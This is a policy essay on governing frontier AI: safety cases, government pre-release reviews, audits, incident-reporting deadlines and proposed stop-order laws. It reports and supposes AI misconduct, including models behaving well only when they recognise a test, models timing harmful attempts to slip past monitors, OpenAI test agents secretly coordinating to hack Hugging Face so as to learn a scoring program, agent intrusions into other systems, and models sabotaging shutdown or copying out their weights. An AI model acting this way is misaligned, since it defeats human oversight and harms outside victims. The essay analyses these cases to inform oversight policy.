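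A control argument is closer to aircraft design. Suppose a model attempts something harmful in one task in 10,000 and a separate monitoring system misses one attempt in 100. If the two failures are independent, a harmful attempt gets past the monitor once in a million tasks. About 30,000 trials without a harmful attempt would be enough to establish the model's rate, and about 300 attempts without a miss would be enough to establish the monitor's. Testing the combined rate directly would take about 3 million trials.

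Unlike a broken flight computer, however, a capable model might choose when to attempt harm. If it does so mainly when the monitor is likely to miss it, the two probabilities are no longer independent, and the true rate could be close to one in 10,000. Developers can partly address this by having people, or another model, try as hard as they can to get past the safeguards. That shows how well the safeguards work against those attackers, but a future model may be better at getting past them.

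#### Models that recognise a test

Trustworthiness is the hardest claim to support, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Training could produce the same behaviour in an AI model without anyone intending it, if the model is rewarded for behaving well in situations that look like tests.

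Models can already recognise many tests. In a 2025 study by Joe Needham and colleagues, the best model scored 0.83 at distinguishing test transcripts from real ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while people scored 0.92. Later that year, Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model often wrote that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed internal activity linked to this recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more in some tests. This shows that the results depended partly on the model recognising the tests, but it doesn't prove that the model was hiding bad intentions.

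If a model can recognise when it is being tested, the results can seem to prove much more than they do. Suppose a model misbehaves in one real task in 1,000 but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, which it does 99 percent of the time. In 3,000 tests, it would fail to recognise only about 30, so there is a 97 percent chance that the testers would see no misbehaviour. They would report a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, although the 30 tests the model did not recognise can only show that the rate is below about 1 in 10.

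Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by replaying tasks from real users, and can look inside the model for signs that it has recognised one. Neither method is reliable enough to support a claim about one failure in a million. Aircraft engineers know what each part is for and can often predict how it will break, but nobody can yet understand a large model's weights in that way. Levy and Perl report that mathematical proofs of a network's behaviour become impractical beyond a few thousand artificial neurons.

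A safety case can also give false confidence. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. An official review found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because they assumed that an aircraft with such a long record must be safe.

A safety case for AI can therefore reasonably support a limited claim, for example that a model lacks a particular skill or can't reach the internet from a test environment. It can't yet do for a highly capable model what design analysis does for an airliner. An authority aware of these limits could still use safety cases to decide how much freedom to give a model, and ask for stronger evidence as the model's abilities grew.

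### The American voluntary review

The United States has chosen to review AI models without the power to block them. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework for reviewing "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency would use the benchmark to decide whether a model belongs in that category.

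Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The public may have to wait longer. The order states that this part does not authorise compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Congress could still create such a requirement by law.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, a previous draft allowed 90 days, and an early version would have made the review mandatory. Thirty days is enough to run tests like the UK AI Security Institute's network attack, but too short to find out how people will use a model. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but excellent at designing biological viruses would not qualify.

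The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). In September a coalition from the left and right called for the framework to be published. Large companies had already seen it, but open-source developers had largely been left out, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. CBS News confirmed on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), and it seemed to remain unpublished in early December.

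There are good reasons to keep some of the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass, and attackers might learn from them. But the government could publish the pass mark, the procedure and the rules for choosing partners without revealing the questions. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the order has no criteria for choosing trusted partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use such powers against companies they dislike.

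A voluntary review can also become compulsory in practice, because a company that depends on government contracts might not feel free to refuse. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thinks the secrecy makes this more likely, and would prefer mostly unclassified tests by a civilian agency. If the review did become compulsory, the result could be a licensing system without the published standards and right of appeal that would normally restrain one.

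Since September the administration has relied on companies to regulate themselves. Six of them signed a one-page voluntary accord on 29 September, agreeing to internal controls and outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that they committed on 3 December to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. These commitments do not give the government the power to refuse a release.

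### What OpenAI and Anthropic want

In *The AI policy window is open*, OpenAI's statement of 9 September, Lehane (2026) calls on Congress to pass compulsory, common requirements for testing and independent assessment at a handful of well-funded laboratories. He doesn't say that a model would have to pass before the public could use it, though the statement is sometimes read as a call for approval before release. He does describe a test of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour that OpenAI's own rules require before wider use inside the company.

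Under OpenAI's plan, the evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Under Anthropic's plan, which borrows from aircraft certification, the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for the government to have authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments".

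Compulsory tests without a veto would fall short of pre-approval but would still be worth having, because a company that released a model after a bad result would find it hard to claim ignorance in court. Both companies would also benefit from rules that reassured customers and were expensive for smaller rivals. However, Anthropic (2026) limits its proposal to developers with over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or over $1 billion in yearly AI research spending, which would exempt most of those rivals.

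### China's security assessment and filing

China already requires something close to pre-approval. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials review the company's documents and test the model, and in practice the company waits for their acceptance before launching. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the process.

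The Chinese system has the numerical endpoints that Levy and Perl find missing elsewhere. A 2024 technical standard requires a company to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of at least 1,000 of these questions, at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions that it should not answer, and may refuse no more than 5 percent of a harmless set. The last requirement is sensible because a model could otherwise pass by refusing nearly everything.

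These pass marks are far too low to rule out a catastrophe. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still meet the 90 percent requirement. Even a perfect score would show only, by the 3/n rule, that the failure rate was below about 0.3 percent. The standard is better suited to its main purpose of keeping most answers within limits set by the government. Those limits cover discrimination, privacy and political content, and Levy and Perl note that services have to respect "core socialist values".

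Under the Chinese rules, the government has reviewed hundreds of AI services before release, and the industry has still grown. But a veto over AI models can become a tool of censorship, as it has in China, which is one reason an American law would need to limit the authority to specific dangerous abilities. The Chinese rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, so a company can train a model and use it internally without review.

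## Monitoring after release and the power to stop

Approval before release is a judgement about a model at one moment. Afterwards, customers connect the model to new tools, attackers look for ways around its safeguards, and the developer keeps updating it. Monitoring can reveal dangers that the earlier tests missed, but it protects people only if someone acts on the results, so a government needs the power to stop a developer that won't act.

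### What each kind of monitoring can detect

Most AI laws start with a published safety plan, often called a framework. The developer describes which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Readers can spot a missing safeguard or compare the plan with a rival's, but they can't tell from the plan whether the company's staff follow it.

An outside auditor can partly check whether a company follows its plan. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, auditors see more confidential material and examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI. Only at the fourth could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and nobody can yet carry out an audit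 at either of the top two levels. A clean audit today is therefore fairly good evidence that a company follows its plan if the company is honest, but weak evidence if it isn't.

An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to expire automatically when the conditions it depends on change, and they want automated checks between full audits.

Incident reports cover failures that no test or audit predicted. A nuclear plant's operator has to notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour of declaring an emergency, and within eight hours of finding, for example, that a main safety barrier has seriously deteriorated. An agency that receives reports from several companies may see a pattern that none of them could see alone, although companies can report only what they have noticed.

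Whistleblowers can reveal what a company has noticed but not disclosed. SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who report certain risks or violations, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). It mainly covers staff whose work involves critical safety risks, so an engineer on another team who discovers a hidden incident may have less protection. The FRONTIER Act has no section on whistleblowers, although its predecessor, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), had one. This omission is strange because the bill relies heavily on audits, and employees are the most likely to know when a company has misled its auditors.

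### Duties and deadlines

In March 2025, experts advising California's governor recommended disclosure of risks, independent evaluation of models and protection for whistleblowers, and asked legislators to consider a system for reporting harmful models (KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025) lists all four). SB 53 adopted everything except compulsory independent evaluation. Later laws and proposals mostly add outside checks or shorten the deadlines:

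| Law or proposal | Outside checks | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Whistleblower protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Voluntary | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Voluntary | 72 hours | None of its own |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Outside evaluation under a voluntary code, with exceptions | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code | Through general EU law |
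| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yearly audit, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Government checks after a stop order | 15 days | No |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered evaluators | 72 hours for an evaluator who finds an imminent risk | Yes |
| California's November proposal | Licensed verifiers | 48 hours | Adds contractors and former employees |

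Like the other state laws, Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to publish a framework and disclose how they handle catastrophic risk, according to *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article from the nonprofit Fathom.

The definition of an incident matters at least as much as the deadline. In California, stolen model weights or loss of control over a model count only if someone dies or is injured. A developer must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred, and any case in which a model deceives the developer to get around its controls and this makes a catastrophe materially more likely. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes this as a high bar and reports that advocates want it lowered. New York's definition is nearly the same.

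The FRONTIER Act would require companies to report stolen weights or loss of control even if nobody was hurt. This would make it much easier to learn from near misses, but the bill doesn't define "loss of control", so one company might report every agent that ignores an instruction, while another might wait until it could no longer switch a model off.

Most of these reports would be confidential. According to the California Legislature's summary of SB 53, the public has no right to see reports of incidents or of risks from internal use. Secrecy makes companies more willing to admit problems and keeps useful details from attackers, but it also leaves outsiders unable to check whether the agency did anything. The FRONTIER Act would give Congress and the president a yearly summary of incidents without company names, but it wouldn't require anyone to publish the summary.

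### When developers pay their own inspectors

Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, an auditor would check whether a company follows its own plan, and a licensed verifier would judge whether the largest developers' precautions are good enough. The verifier would have to report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If new information showed that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the verifier would have seven days to tell both.

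The developer chooses and pays the verifier. It also pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result, and the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. Anthropic's draft bill has a similar rule on fees, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. These rules prevent the crudest bribery, but a verifier that hopes for another contract next year still has reason to please the developer. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that a staff member at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told California senators that evaluators are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

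An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much auditors' reports can depend on how the auditors are chosen, paid and checked. Factories there hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) changed the rules for a random half of the factories in their study. Auditors were assigned to these factories at random, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

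The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which one mattered most. Pollution is also far easier to remeasure than the safety of an AI model. Still, the experiment strongly supports an option in California's November proposal to have officials assign evaluators instead of letting companies hire their own. Random assignment would be harder with AI, because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model.

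Supporters of the FRONTIER Act rely more on the threat that verifiers could lose their licences. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. In a July statement, Fathom (2026) argues that this makes verifiers "accountable for real-world outcomes". Fathom is not a neutral judge, because it has spent years promoting licensed verifiers.

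The threat of losing a licence is weaker for the rarest disasters. If a verifier's carelessness left a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe each year, it would have about a 90 percent chance of getting through ten years without one. The bill lets the government order an extra assessment to check a verifier's findings, which could catch the carelessness sooner. Victims would have little chance of holding the verifier to account, because the bill protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone can prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organisations would take the work, since one claim could bankrupt them, but this much protection leaves losing the licence as almost the only penalty for carelessness.

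The bill has a larger gap after a verifier finds a problem. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do, and the verifier then has a week to judge whether that is enough. The bill sets fines for failing to respond but no direct penalty for failing to make the repairs, though later regulations might add one. If the developer's answer is inadequate, the government's main power is an emergency order, which it can issue only when a catastrophic risk is imminent. Fathom wants officials to be able to push companies to fix such problems earlier, which seems the most important improvement anyone has suggested to the bill.

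Some in the industry have the opposite complaint. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes criticism of an "aggressive auditing regime" in the June draft. Inspectors need access to valuable secrets, and each person given access could leak them. The FRONTIER Act deals with this risk by letting developers impose security rules, such as making auditors read documents on the company's premises.

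California already has part of such a system. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verifiers, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. The state must publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 and finish the main work on the register by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

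### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with about 1,200 AI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, which investigated afterwards, found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. From 11 to 13 July, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code for other developers. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

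Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably done it, and moved to contain them. By 23 July it had told the public, calling the incident "unprecedented", according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). OpenAI and METR published detailed reports on 26 August.

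The victim noticed the attack before the developer, OpenAI, which identified its agents nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. A developer closely watching its agents' outgoing connections might have stopped the attack on the first day.

SB 53 was already in force, but it did not clearly require a report. Because the attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents' secret messages counted as deception that made a catastrophe materially more likely. The test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests that deliberately provoke deception probably wouldn't apply. It is less clear whether the messages deceived OpenAI or merely went unnoticed.

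### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an AI agent entered a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The intrusion became known in August, and the Australian government received a report on 10 September, 84 days after the agent entered the portal.

Between 44 and 74 of those days passed before anyone discovered the intrusion, and the report took another 10 to 40 days. A reporting deadline can shorten only the second delay, because the deadline is counted from when the developer learns of the incident.

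The table applies each deadline to both cases. The Medicare dates assume that the developer learned of the intrusion on 31 August, the most generous assumption.

| Rule | Hugging Face report due | Medicare report due |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 4 August, if the conduct counted as dangerous deception | 15 September, on the same condition |
| New York RAISE Act, if it had been in force | 23 July, on the same condition | 3 September, on the same condition |
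| EU code of practice | 25 July, if it counted as a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 September, on the same condition |
| FRONTIER Act | 23 July, if it counted as loss of control | 3 September, on the same condition |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 4 August, unless it counted as part of a test | 15 September, on the same condition |
| California's November proposal | 22 July | 2 September |

Only SB 53 and the EU's rules were in force last summer, and it is doubtful that the EU's rules covered models their developers had not released. The Illinois and New York laws had not taken effect. Illinois took most of its wording from California, so its law would probably have left the same doubt.

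A company that followed the FRONTIER Act would have reported the Medicare intrusion at least a week before 10 September. Under a 15-day rule, the actual report on 10 September would have been on time if the developer had discovered the intrusion on or after 26 August. But these deadlines apply to reports to California, the European Commission or the American government. None of the American laws or bills would require a developer to tell the victim, and the FRONTIER Act would direct officials to share reports only with staff who need to see them. The developer could therefore have complied fully without anyone telling Australia about the intrusion.

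The AI Kill Switch Act has a different weakness, which is that it excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing" (U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026)). The exclusion is sensible for bad behaviour that stays inside a test, since the purpose of testing is to find it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also in a test, so OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report. The bill's text dates from 13 July, a week before OpenAI traced the attack, although news reports presented it as a response to the hack because its sponsors introduced it on 23 July, just after OpenAI's disclosure. Congress could limit the exclusion to behaviour that affects nobody outside the test.

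There were other late discoveries. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. Cutting a deadline from 15 days to 48 hours saves at most 13 days, but some of these intrusions went unnoticed for weeks or months. Rules requiring developers to record and review what their agents do on the internet would probably help more, as would a duty to warn victims.

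### How each proposal would stop a model

In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' attacks. A lawsuit may win compensation, but it takes months or years, and an agent can do its damage in hours. Congress and California are therefore considering stop orders. The four leading proposals differ in who decides, what that person must find and when a court gets involved:

| Proposal | Who decides | What they must find | When a court gets involved |
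|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Department of Commerce's request | A near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Before the order |
| California's November proposal | State officials | An imminent catastrophic threat, or a serious risk of losing control | After the order takes effect |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | Usually only after a final order, up to 45 days later |
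| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | That a listed incident has happened | After the order takes effect |

#### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft restricts the government the most. Baker Botts explains that the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A chemical weapon apparently would not qualify. Only the Department of Commerce could ask for an order, only a federal judge in Washington could grant one, and no other agency could suspend a model.

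A company that writes the rules for stopping its own products has an interest in making those rules hard to use. Anthropic's spokesperson called the proposals "sensible policies", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The draft, which was still early and private in November, would also impose tests, public reports and outside evaluation on Anthropic, so it is more than an attempt to escape regulation.

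#### California's proposal

California's plan is in the report "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", which Newsom presented on 18 November. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes how an emergency order would work. Officials would need compelling evidence to issue one, and it would take effect at once. The developer could then ask a court to suspend it while the case continued. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger passed. The state's emergency office would investigate after each order and update its safety advice.

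The state would use this power when a company refused to contain a dangerous system itself, according to CalMatters. Developers would also have to show in advance that they could shut their models down. The proposal isn't law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation once he takes office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

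If passed, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside checks and incident reports. That would remove much of California's plan, including the 48-hour deadline and the state's licensed verifiers. The bill's list of overridden subjects does not include stop orders, so the shutdown power might survive, though developers would surely challenge it. The rewritten bill that Trahan has summarised would give states more freedom to keep stricter laws.

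#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue two kinds of order, provisional and final. The Secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary judgement, without a technical assessment. If the danger was too urgent, the company would get no warning before the order arrived. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, unless the Secretary replaced it with a final one. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a new finding.

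The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide the outcome. If both used all their time, the Secretary would reach a decision on day 40, leaving only five days to issue a final order, which is a useful limit on delay. However, no court could review a provisional order until there was a final order, unless the company claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. An official could therefore suspend a model for several weeks and let the order lapse without having to defend it in court.

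Anyone who violated an order could be fined up to $10 million a day. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $55 million a day, so it might be tempted to pay the fine rather than comply. The bill therefore also allows prison sentences of up to ten years for people who wilfully break an order or tell others to.

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

This bill covers systems trained with more than $100 million of computing power, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such systems. The companies would have to be able to cut off a user, stop a model from running or shut it down completely. The government would also consider requiring intermediate steps, such as slowing the model or switching customers to an older version.

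The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after an incident. Some of the listed incidents involve ten deaths or $100 million in damage, which is serious but much less than the catastrophe in the other proposals. Others need not harm anyone, such as a model sabotaging an attempt to shut it down or hiding its abilities from a monitor. The bill could therefore stop a model that resists control earlier than Anthropic's draft would, but it couldn't stop one that follows instructions, even if tests had shown that it could help someone build a weapon.

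The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and would get an answer within five days, but it would have to obey in the meantime. It could also go to a federal appeals court.

Representative Ted Lieu, one of the sponsors, wanted Congress to pass the bill by the end of 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026)). Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in early January unless it becomes law first. In the new Congress, Democrats will hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, short of the 290 and 67 votes needed to override a presidential veto. 80,000 Hours sees signs that kill switches, incident reports and whistleblower protection could win enough votes to override a veto, but says the evidence is unclear.

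The European Union already has a similar power. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to tell the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, even if the danger is not imminent, and to fine a developer that refuses.

### Two Anthropic models and the export rules

The American government has already taken models offline without any of these laws. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic halted access to two of its models because of export controls. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and customers got the models back the next day, according to The News International.

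Export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreigners. They were a quick way to stop the models, but the law behind them does not require officials to consider whether a model is about to cause a disaster. It also lacks most of the protections in the new proposals, such as a published finding, a fixed time limit and a prompt hearing. An official could use the same law to stop the models of a company they disliked.

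Anthropic's draft would close this route by barring every other agency from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act would close it only partly. Its emergency orders would be the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but a president who gave a different reason, such as keeping the technology from China, could apparently still use export controls.

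### Should the danger have to be imminent?

Three of the four proposals require some kind of imminent danger, although California would also accept a serious risk of losing control. The requirement limits abuse, because officials can nearly always find some possibility of harm in a powerful model. Without a strict test, they could threaten any company that criticised the president or refused a government contract. Anthropic has reason to worry about this after its dispute with the Department of War.

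A shutdown also hurts people who have done nothing wrong. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the problem of businesses that depend on a model and might lose it without warning. If a hospital used the model to sort emergency calls, a shutdown order meant to save lives could also lead to deaths.

Another argument for a strict test is that monitoring depends on companies admitting their problems. If one worrying report could get a product taken off the market, staff would have a strong reason to describe problems vaguely or not look for them.

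The case against the test is that officials may not be able to meet it until it is too late. OpenAI did not know who was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face until at least a week after the attack. Judges can grant emergency orders within a day, but somebody must first have evidence to show them. With an engineered pathogen, there might be no clear evidence until people fall ill.

Some dangers never become imminent. Suppose a model creates a 1 percent chance each year of a disaster that kills a million people. The expected loss is 10,000 deaths a year, but the chance of the disaster on any given day is only about 1 in 36,500. An official who had to wait until the disaster was imminent could wait for decades and then be too late.

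The wording of the FRONTIER Act may allow for this. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk. On a literal reading, the risk has to exist now but the disaster doesn't have to be near, so the model in the example might qualify. A judge might instead give "imminent" its everyday meaning, so Congress should say which reading it wants.

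A lower standard would not help if officials were unwilling to use it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) both had broad powers, but the NRC was much readier to use them. It closed the Peach Bottom plant because operators had been sleeping on duty, without waiting for signs of an accident. The FAA expected more Boeing 737 MAX crashes after the first, but didn't ground the plane until 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and after China and the European Union had done so.

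Larger interventions also need stronger evidence. Suppose a model earns its developer $50 million a day, so a ten-day suspension costs $500 million. If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the suspension is worth it if it lowers the probability of disaster by at least 1 in 2,000. Few people would call a danger of that size imminent. Counting customers' losses could raise that threshold several times over, but it would probably still be well below the probability a strict court would require. A permanent ban would need far stronger evidence, because its costs keep growing.

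This suggests that the standard should depend on what the government wants to do. Officials could order a short pause or a limit on one dangerous ability if they had credible evidence of a serious risk, even if the disaster wasn't near. They would need a judge's approval to continue for more than a week or two. The Kill Switch Act's graduated steps and California's preference for the least restrictive measure both support this approach. The risk of abuse would be much smaller than under a law that allowed 45 days without court approval, but some would remain, since a company could lose a major contract if it were offline for even a week at the wrong moment.

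### What a stop order cannot reach

A stop order works best on a model that runs only on its developer's servers. It cannot switch off other people's copies of published weights. The FRONTIER Act's orders would extend to modified versions of a model and to new models trained largely on its outputs, but they would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. They would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights, a thief who had stolen them, or a foreign company that had built a similar model.

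A law can cover models that a company uses only internally, but officials would have difficulty detecting that use. The FRONTIER Act would expressly let the Secretary suspend a model that only the company's staff use. The Kill Switch Act doesn't mention internal use and defines a covered company partly by what it offers to customers, so a developer might argue that an unreleased model was exempt. Under either act, officials would have to know that the model exists. Customers quickly notice when a public chatbot disappears, but nobody outside the company would notice if an internal model kept running after an order to stop. The Kill Switch Act would let officials check compliance by inspecting the site and the company's records. Newsom asked his experts to consider placing an independent verifier inside the laboratory, who could check compliance continuously.

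*California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) describes a proposal under which the state could cap developers' internal use of AI to design more capable AI. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they devote to automating their research. A cap would apply before a dangerous model existed, but it would be difficult to enforce because ordinary programming help and automated research can use the same model and the same chips.

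The order also works only if the developer can still carry it out. If an agent had copied its model's weights to computers around the world, closing the developer's data centre would leave those copies running. No order can take back data that an agent has already stolen or pathogen instructions that someone has already saved.
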